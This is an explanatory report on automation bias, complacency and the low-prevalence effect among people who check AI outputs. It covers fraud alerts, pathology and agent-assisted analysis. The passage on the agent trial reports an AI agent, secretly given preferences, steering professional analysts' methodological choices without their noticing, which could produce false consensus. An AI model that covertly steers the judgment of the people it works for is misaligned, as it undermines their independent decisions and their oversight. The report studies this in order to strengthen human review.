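# Automation bias and complacency in organizations that use AI, and how reviews and measurements counter them

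## What automation bias and complacency are

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Complacency is checking such a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Researchers studied both among pilots long before today's AI systems existed. Both now concern any organization that acts on AI outputs and assigns a person to check them, since that person may be the only safeguard against the consequences of a wrong output.

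The Singaporean bank OCBC is one such organization. It searches for money mules, customers whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at the bank, describe its detection system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. Each week a machine-learning model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.8 raise alerts, and analysts investigate about 100 cases a week. In December 2025 they confirmed 89% of those cases as mules. The rate under the bank's older system of fixed rules was 61%.

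In this example, the analyst is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. The hundred cases form an exception queue, a list of cases that the system sends to people instead of settling itself. Each score is a probabilistic output, meaning that it is correct only with some probability, even if that probability isn't displayed. An account with a score of 0.9 may belong to a mule, or to a student whose account activity was unusual that month.

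### Scores, calibration and fluent text

A confidence score is a number for how likely an output is to be right. It is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are right. For example, about 80% of the accounts that score 0.8 should turn out to be mules. Perfect calibration means Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual share of outputs that are right. Raw model scores often need correcting, so OCBC fits a second, simpler model on held-out cases to turn them into probabilities. The remaining error was 0.021 for scores of 0.8 and above.

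Good calibration does not by itself show which outputs are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, a system that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. At OCBC, such a system would give every alert a confidence of 0.89. That figure would be exactly right on average but wouldn't help anyone find the eleven false alerts in each hundred.

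A model's estimates of its own success can also be far too high to take literally and still help someone decide which problems to start with. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open problems in geometry. Over the 87 problems that counted, its mean estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. It did better on the problems it rated at 75% or higher, solving 4 of 17, than on the rest, where it solved 5 of 70.

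OCBC also uses a language model to turn the ten factors that weighed most in a score into a short narrative, which analysts reported made alerts easier to triage. When the bank tried three language models on 20 confirmed cases, one of the most common faults was exaggerating a factor's weight, occasionally tenfold. Zhang and colleagues warn that plausible narratives can still subtly misstate the evidence and may sway the analyst.

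A language model's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. The model assigns probabilities to its possible answers internally, but users normally don't see them and must judge from the wording, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, which used models that have long been superseded, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the added length didn't improve accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants reported more confidence on average when the model was right than when it was wrong, but this average difference is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

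A user can ask a model how sure it is, but the reliability of the answer varies between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated probabilities by the average squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. The top two models scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester at 0.105. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, is therefore too pessimistic about the best models when it argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, learned from how people express confidence and not from how often they are right. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, so an organization has to test its own model's stated confidence on its own task before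 relying on it.

Hedging words are a less reliable sign of a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the internal confidence of 13 models from how consistently they answered when asked repeatedly, then compared it with phrases such as "I think". The confidence behind a given phrase varied with the kind of task, and different phrases often reflected about the same confidence.

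Users can misread a confidence percentage even when it is accurate. When Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. The sample is too small to show how common this belief is, but a reviewer who held it would check high-confidence answers least, including those that were wrong.

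### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, even though other evidence called for action. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

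Both errors can occur at OCBC. An analyst makes a commission error by confirming an innocent customer as a mule because of a high score, when the file shows an ordinary explanation. Omission errors take more care to identify. In the bank's tests, roughly one in five true mules scored below 0.8 and so raised no alert, though this is an estimate because the tests covered only cases that someone had reviewed. The bank accepts these misses because a lower threshold would produce more alerts than its analysts could handle. Such a miss is the system's error. It becomes an analyst's omission error if, for example, the analyst already has a victim's complaint and sets it aside because the system raised no alert.

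Complacency is about how much a person checks, while automation bias is about how they use the available evidence. An analyst who opens only one file in five is complacent, even in a month when every alert is correct. An analyst who reads every file closely but accepts the score when the file plainly contradicts it shows automation bias without complacency.

Complacency is hard to prove. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, relays the argument that an observer must show that someone checked less often than was optimal, and that the optimum is very difficult to define. Researchers have often used a more practical measure, whether people detect fewer malfunctions with automation than when they do the task by hand, but it doesn't show how much checking would have been enough. The error rate and the stakes can help in judging that. If a system is wrong about one alert in ten, and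 its alerts can brand a customer a criminal, opening the file every time is warranted.

### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) divides automation bias into weak and strong forms by how the person treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, the reviewer follows the system without consulting available evidence. This overlaps with complacency, and the paper treats it as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the reviewer knows of the contrary evidence but defers to the system, giving its judgment more authority than their own.

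Evidence counts as within reach only if a person with the right expertise could, with reasonable effort, recognize that it conflicts with the system's output. If the workload makes checking impossible, the error is not automation bias on this account. That is a fair way to apportion blame, but the organization is still left with a wrong output that nobody caught.

As an example of the weak form, the paper cites an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulator. In simple scenarios, wrong computer advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, and the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. For the strong form, it cites a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then with AI. In 67 of 560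 assisted estimates, they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

A pathologist who is unsure, and has seen the AI do well, is arguably sensible to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy and then sees that an AI has labeled the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data includes few gig workers like this applicant, but defers because the AI is usually right. The charge of bias is convincing in this case because the officer had a specific reason to doubt this particular output.

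The pathology figures are less convincing because the same act of deferring counts as bias in 38 cases and as good use of advice in 29, depending only on the outcome. A trust game that the paper also cites provides better evidence. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

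### Right or wrong, accepted or overridden

A reviewed output falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI was right and whether the reviewer accepted the output. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 882 correct outputs stand | 18 correct outputs changed |
| **AI wrong** | 40 errors get through | 60 errors caught |

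Three rates describe the table:

- The error rate, e, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change: 18 of 900, or 2%.

The override frequency is the share of all outputs that reviewers reject or change, whether rightly or wrongly. Here it is 78 of 1,000, or 7.8%. It is usually the easiest of these figures to obtain because calculating it doesn't require knowing who was right. For the other three, someone must determine the correct answer independently of the reviewer.

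Analysts at the bank OCBC rejected 11% of the alerts they reviewed. This override rate equals the error rate among those alerts only if wrong confirmations and wrong rejections cancel out. When an analyst confirms a false alert, it raises the share of alerts confirmed, which was 89%. The bank also adds confirmed cases to the data it uses to retrain the model, so the mistake can become a training example.

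### Too much reliance and too little

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities, for instance by accepting a wrong output. Trust is a feeling, and only one cause of this behavior. A reviewer who has little trust in a system may still accept its outputs to save time. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring outputs that should have been accepted. In the table, overreliance corresponds to errors that get through, and underreliance to correct outputs that are changed. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and overriding wrong ones, so it requires both a high d and a low f. A reviewer who rejects every output lets no errors through but is useless, because they also reject every correct output.

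The older names for the two failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They defined "use" as the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, and "abuse" as the automation of a task by managers or designers without regard for its effects on the people who work with it. They wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored how rare the real event was. By that reasoning, OCBC's old rules, which produced 39 false alerts in every hundred, encouraged disuse, while misuse is the more likely danger with its new model, which produces 11.

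People who have seen a system fail may also stop using it even when it is still better than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. When asked to imagine an answer that was confident and wrong, one person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said, "I would probably not use AI again." Practitioners sometimes call this trust decay, but they also use that phrase when people scrutinize a system less as they get used to it. The two problems need opposite remedies, so the rest of this report uses "trust decay" only for users' growing loss of trust in an AI system and "complacency" for fading scrutiny.

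## Why people check less when an AI is usually right

Reviewers tend to start out careful. For example, a new analyst reviewing money-mule alerts at OCBC might spend the first month opening every file and working through the transactions before looking at the score. If about nine in ten alerts turn out to be right, a few months later the analyst might read the model's narrative first and look only for transactions that fit it. Eventually, the analyst might decide most cases after only glancing at the score.

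People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, can become less careful in the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is a position paper and draws partly on users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that people become less careful than of how much less careful they become.

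The analyst might check less because other work competes for attention, because false alerts have become hard to notice, or because checking no longer seems worth the time. These causes mix in practice, but distinguishing them helps in choosing a remedy. A lighter workload would help a distracted analyst but not one who has decided that checking is a waste of time.

### Attention moves to other work

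Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), argued that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. They used the term "complacency potential" for a readiness to monitor less closely, which depends on the person's attitude to technology, the system's reliability and consistency, and the workload. When several tasks compete for attention, this readiness leads the person to look at the raw evidence less often, or to look without taking it in. This usually does no harm because the system is usually right, so the habit grows stronger. If the system does fail, the result is an omission or a commission error.

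An AI's errors should lead people to check more, but only if they notice the errors. In the invented table above, the reviewers overrode 78 of 1,000 outputs, so they would estimate the error rate at 7.8% when it was 10%. If their catch rate then fell from 60% to 30%, they would override only 48, and the system would seem to have improved.

Much of the early evidence comes from a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults keep a target centred with a joystick and move fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The computer fixed those it detected. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. For some participants, the computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it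 always caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the computer could miss faults and that they had to catch the ones it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the people whose computer's reliability changed caught more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people whose computer's reliability was constant stayed low. The level of reliability made no significant difference. When reliability was constant, people whose computer missed seven faults in 16 were as inattentive as those whose computer missed two.

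That result fits poorly with the simple view that people relax because a system is usually right. The researchers' explanation was that people settle early on a fixed idea of how a machine behaves, which routine and repetition then reinforce. But both levels of reliability tested were far below those of many current systems, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when accuracy rises from 95% to 99.9%.

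The effect depended on divided attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. After about 20 minutes of handling three tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability detected fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. An analyst who reviews alerts between phone calls is therefore more likely to miss an AI's errors than one who does nothing else, at least over a 30-minute session. The experiments don't show what months of undivided reviewing would do.

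Expertise offers little protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it. Writing about medicine, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) explain that complacency is partly "learned carelessness", which experienced clinicians have had as much opportunity to learn as anyone else.

### Errors become too rare to notice

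Even a reviewer with no other work can miss errors because they seldom occur. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

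Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. This is strong evidence because the images were identical and the readers were experts, though the researchers had picked fairly subtle cancers. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners.

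People can miss very rare targets much more often than less rare ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may come from lack of practice, since players had hardly seen the rarest items before.

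People miss rare things partly because they demand more evidence before reporting them. In the 2005 experiment, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer who did the same would catch fewer wrong outputs and wrongly change fewer correct ones, so both d and f would fall. People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, meaning that the searcher inspects less of the picture before answering that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers to an incomplete search, in which the eyes never settle near the cancer.

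Mind wandering may explain more of the effect than researchers had thought. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group that rarely saw a T. But it can't explain the whole effect. People whose minds wandered took longer to answer that no T was present, while people for whom the T was rare answered faster, as one would expect if they gave up early.

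Trying harder does not seem to help people much in spotting rare targets. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in Scientific American, says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of their behaviour, even when they know that the target matters. Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others improved detection of rare ones, but how often a target appeared still influenced performance more than its reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls this tendency to miss rare targets stubborn, which is one reason for interest in planted errors, which make errors less rare.

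These findings apply most directly to checking an AI's output when the reviewer also searches images, as in radiology. Checking a written summary is a different task, because a wrong date looks just like a right one and the reviewer has to compare it with the source. None of these studies tested that task. Still, reading the summary without opening the source is clearly similar to quitting early, and mind wandering and a demand for stronger evidence could affect any kind of checking.

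Reviewers may also encounter errors less often than the error rate suggests. OCBC's analysts reject about 11 alerts in 100, which is close to the 10% condition in the letter search. But suppose one AI summary in ten contains a single false statement, and each summary makes ten statements. A reviewer who checks each statement then encounters one error per hundred statements, and a particular kind of error, such as an invented account number, may appear once in thousands.

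### Checking stops paying for itself

A reviewer may also stop checking after weighing the cost. Let L be the loss from a wrong output that gets through and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

e × d × L > c.

If an AI's error rate is 2%, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error costs $1,000, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16 on average. A check that costs $10 is then worth doing. If the error rate falls to 1%, the same check saves $8, and a sensible reviewer stops checking. The break-even error rate is c/(d × L), where c is the cost of a check, d is the catch rate and L is the loss from a missed error. In this example it is 1.25%.

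The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do by changing correct outputs, which is (1 − e) × f × M, where M is the cost of one wrong change. If f is 2% and M is $100, this lowers the value of each check by about $2. The formula also treats the catch rate, d, as fixed, but reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If d fell from 80% to 60% as the error rate halved, a check would save $6 instead of $8. Better AI therefore weakens the case for checking, both because there are fewer errors to find and because reviewers get worse at finding them.

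Checks can cost far more than $10. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who spends 11 hours verifying them. At $60 an hour, the check costs $660. If the agent makes an error 1% of the time and the check catches 80% of errors, the check is worth its cost only when an undetected error would cost more than $82,500.

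The arithmetic is sound, but a reviewer who applies it from experience can badly underestimate the value of a check when large losses are rare. Suppose that 99 errors in every 100 cost $500 and the other costs $200,000. The average loss is then $2,495, and at an error rate of 1% a check saves about $20. But the $200,000 error appears, on average, only once in 10,000 outputs, so a reviewer who handles 2,000 outputs a year has an 82% chance of getting through the year without one. A reviewer who has seen only $500 errors would value a check at $4 and stop checking.

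Errors can also cluster. A system might have an error rate of 0.5% in 50 weeks of the year and 13.5% in the other two, perhaps because a supplier changed the format of its data. The yearly average is 1%, which is below break-even. Yet with a loss of $1,000 per error, a check saves $4 in an ordinary week and $108 in a bad one. A reviewer who has stopped checking cannot tell which kind of week it is. Something similar happened on a small scale in the flight simulation, when the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection for the last 20 minutes. The people used to constant reliability improved but never caught up with those used to changing reliability.

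Finally, the reviewer who does the check often doesn't bear the loss from a missed error. If a salaried analyst expects to feel only a twentieth of that harm, the check that saves the bank $16 is worth 80 cents to the analyst, who still spends the same time on it. Employers who reward speed give the analyst even less reason to check.

### Whether complacency is a fault

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone monitoring several things can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. This is why they demanded proof, as described earlier, that someone checked less often than was optimal. Their objection weakens the evidence from the flight simulation, because a fault that the computer missed lasted only ten seconds and the experimenters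 had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

Comparing the groups partly answers the objection. Both groups had the same number of faults to catch on average, and the people who caught more did not do significantly worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. The others could apparently have caught more without neglecting those tasks. However, they may have saved themselves effort, and the experiment did not measure how much that was worth.

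*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to supply the missing standard by scoring each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and identifying the most efficient. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others, which fits complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less so. In the model, the best pattern of looking was also the same however reliable the automation was. That is unlikely to hold for an analyst's case files, where a check takes much longer than a glance at a gauge and its value depends directly on the error rate.

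Much of the dispute is about whether to judge checking by the analyst's interests or the bank's. An analyst who skips checks that bring no personal benefit may be acting rationally, but the bank still gets less checking than its error rate and stakes warrant. In this report, that counts as complacency, which implies nothing about the analyst's character. People deserve even less blame for the low-prevalence effect, because they can barely control it.

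If every output carries the same risk, the formula implies that it is optimal to check everything when the error rate is above break-even and nothing when it is below. But the error rate is hard to know. With the $10 check, the $1,000 loss and a catch rate of 80%, the break-even error rate is 1.25%, and a reviewer needs about 300 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. A reviewer who relaxes after 30 clean checks has little evidence of this, because such a run would occur 29% of the time even if 5% of outputs were wrong.

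Because the rate can change, it makes sense to keep checking a sample even after 300 clean results. If the system with two bad weeks a year produced 500 outputs a week, checking all of them would cost $52,000 a year more than it saved. The reviewer could instead check 20 random outputs at the start of each week, before any take effect, and check the rest only after finding an error in the sample. This rule would trigger a full check in about 8% of ordinary weeks and 90% of bad ones, and would save about $71,000 a year after paying for the checks. The rule depends on the reviewer checking the 20 outputs properly. If the reviewer caught only 20% of errors, the sample would reveal a bad week only 42% of the time.

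## What experiments on professionals have found

The flight simulation and the letter search tested volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. Experiments with analysts, pathologists and teachers only partly support the idea that professionals would do better because they know their subject and can check the machine's judgment against their own. The largest effect comes from a trial in which the AI was never clearly wrong.

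### An agent with randomly chosen preferences

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tested how far experts defer to an AI agent. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour of realistic work. All practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative, whose board had to decide whether to roll out a subsidized advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't specified how to measure productivity.

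To estimate the effect, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. A choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and choice. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data or hiding unwelcome results. The agent could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

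The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the rate for each choice in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | One option | Other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
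| Method | Compare changes over time | Compare farms directly, adjusting for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | All members | 81% |

Some of that agreement was chance, since an analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched the coin half the time. If no analyst chose an option because the agent preferred the other one, an 86% match means the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent preferred, and matched the coin by chance in half of them, or 14% of all decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% estimate is 60% to 83%, so the effect is large even at the low end.

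Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to overturn. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Having a view gave little protection. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a preference first, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. Because the coin was fair, the 60% probably rests on only about 20 cases. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, but when the agent argued against two parts of it, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

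The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the final recommendation, but its direct influence there was weaker. As 新智元 reports, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A trial with 50 people can easily miss an effect of that size, so this is weak evidence that the analysts were independent at the last step. By then, the estimate had largely determined the recommendation, since it fell either above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

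Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. In these answers, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

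These answers are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may seem. The survey asked analysts why they had picked one option over the other, and it is natural to answer that with a reason rather than an account of how one came across it. Someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. The answers do show that a manager could not tell from the analysts' justifications how much the agent had contributed.

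The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay hardly matters for the gap between 86% and 50%, which almost any reasonable analysis would find, but it would matter more for the borderline result on the final recommendation. A more serious limit is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which agents don't always do in normal use. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less.

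Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without the agent. Graders who didn't know who had used it found serious errors in six of the 11 analyses, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. This is much weaker evidence than the coin flips because the 11 chose their own group. They may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and one person in a group that small changes the error rate by nine points. Still, it would be unsurprising if the agent both prevented coding mistakes and made most of the judgment calls. An organization that measured only the mistakes would then see an improvement and miss the agent's influence on judgment.

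### Deferring when neither option is wrong

The trial measured the agent's influence on the analysts' choices, so the 86% is not the share of the agent's errors that they accepted. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance normally assumes that each decision has a right answer. The table of accepted and overridden outputs near the start of this report is based on the same assumption. A choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost fits neither row of that table, because neither option is wrong. Such choices have no error rate, catch rate or false override rate. The trial doesn't show how often the same analysts would have accepted a faulty calculation.

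Deferring may have been sensible, since accepting a well-argued suggestion saves time without obviously reducing accuracy when two options are equally defensible and the analyst knows little about farming. A persuasive human colleague might have swayed the analysts as much, but the trial did not include that comparison.

The harm falls on whoever relies on the analysis. Two equally competent analysts could have given the cooperative's board opposite advice because of a coin flip, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found none in either report. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the work while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. On that assumption, the board would take the analyst's signature as a sign of independent judgment.

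In ordinary use, no coin toss decides the agent's preference, but that could make matters worse. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus. Suppose a ministry commissions ten analyses of a policy and nine reach the same conclusion. Their agreement would be strong support if ten analysts had made their own choices, but much weaker if all ten had used one model and adopted its defaults.

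In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the data scientist Turner (2026) draws a practical standard from the trial. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the research question and how other choices might change the conclusions. By this standard, an analyst who can explain this has exercised judgment, even if the agent suggested every choice.

### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

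Medical images often have a right answer, so they allow a direct test of whether experts accept an AI's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran the tumour-cell experiment described earlier. More than half of the 28 participants had over 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

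The AI was a real detection model that made genuine mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images but had substantial error rates on the rest, some of which came from datasets unlike its training data. It still improved the experts' estimates on average. Their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

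Rosbach and colleagues separated two ways in which the AI could mislead. They measured automation bias by whether an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. A case counted if the expert had been on the correct side alone, the AI was on the wrong side, and the expert then joined it. Anchoring is the pull of a number towards itself, whether or not it changes the decision. To measure it, the researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

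F = (1 − w) × I + w × A,

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's, and w is the weight given to the AI.

Suppose an image contains 22% tumour cells and a pathologist working alone estimates 18%. If the AI gives 40% and the pathologist weights both figures equally, the final estimate is 29%, which crosses the threshold, so this is automation bias as well as anchoring. If the AI gives 28%, the same weighting produces a final estimate of 23%. The AI's output is on the wrong side of the threshold and has anchored the pathologist, but the final estimate is still on the correct side and is closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate.

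In the experiment, automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. The experts must have accepted more than 7% of the AI's harmful outputs, because the 560 include all the estimates for which the AI was on the correct side of the threshold. Experts' estimates of tumour cells also vary a great deal, so some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold on a second look even without AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it could not measure how often this happens.

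Anchoring was far more widespread. In the researchers' statistical model of the expert's second estimate, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's initial estimate 0.55. Some of the 0.44 may not reflect the AI's influence, because the AI's figure and the expert's second estimate both depend on what is in the image and would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI. Anchoring was weaker when the AI's figure was poor, but it didn't disappear.

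Whether such anchoring is a bias depends on the quality of the advice. The average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than either one, and Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that giving advice a weight of about 50% is rational in that case. People typically give it only about 30%. By that standard, the pathologists used the AI sensibly on average but had difficulty telling when to stop relying on it.

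The 7% rate is close to what older medical research found. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Rosbach and colleagues report that the studies in that review found rates from 6% to 11%. Five studies they name date from 1999 to 2006, and most concerned discrete decisions that didn't involve images, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

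Another estimate in this older literature is that wrong advice from a decision-support system makes a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. Rosbach and colleagues attribute it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs. If the increase is relative, clinicians who are wrong in 20% of cases on their own would be wrong in about 25% when the system gives wrong advice. The 26% figure isn't comparable to the 7%, which is the rate of reversals among all assisted judgments, including those where the advice was good.

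### The same wrong score, labelled AI or human

People also follow bad advice from other people, so an experiment that shows only AI advice can't isolate the effect of the advice coming from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated this effect by changing only the label. Education experts reviewed identical student work, each piece shown with a deliberately inaccurate score that they could revise. At random, the score was labeled as a person's or an AI's, and was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers, who had preregistered their plan, measured how far the revised score remained from an objective rating.

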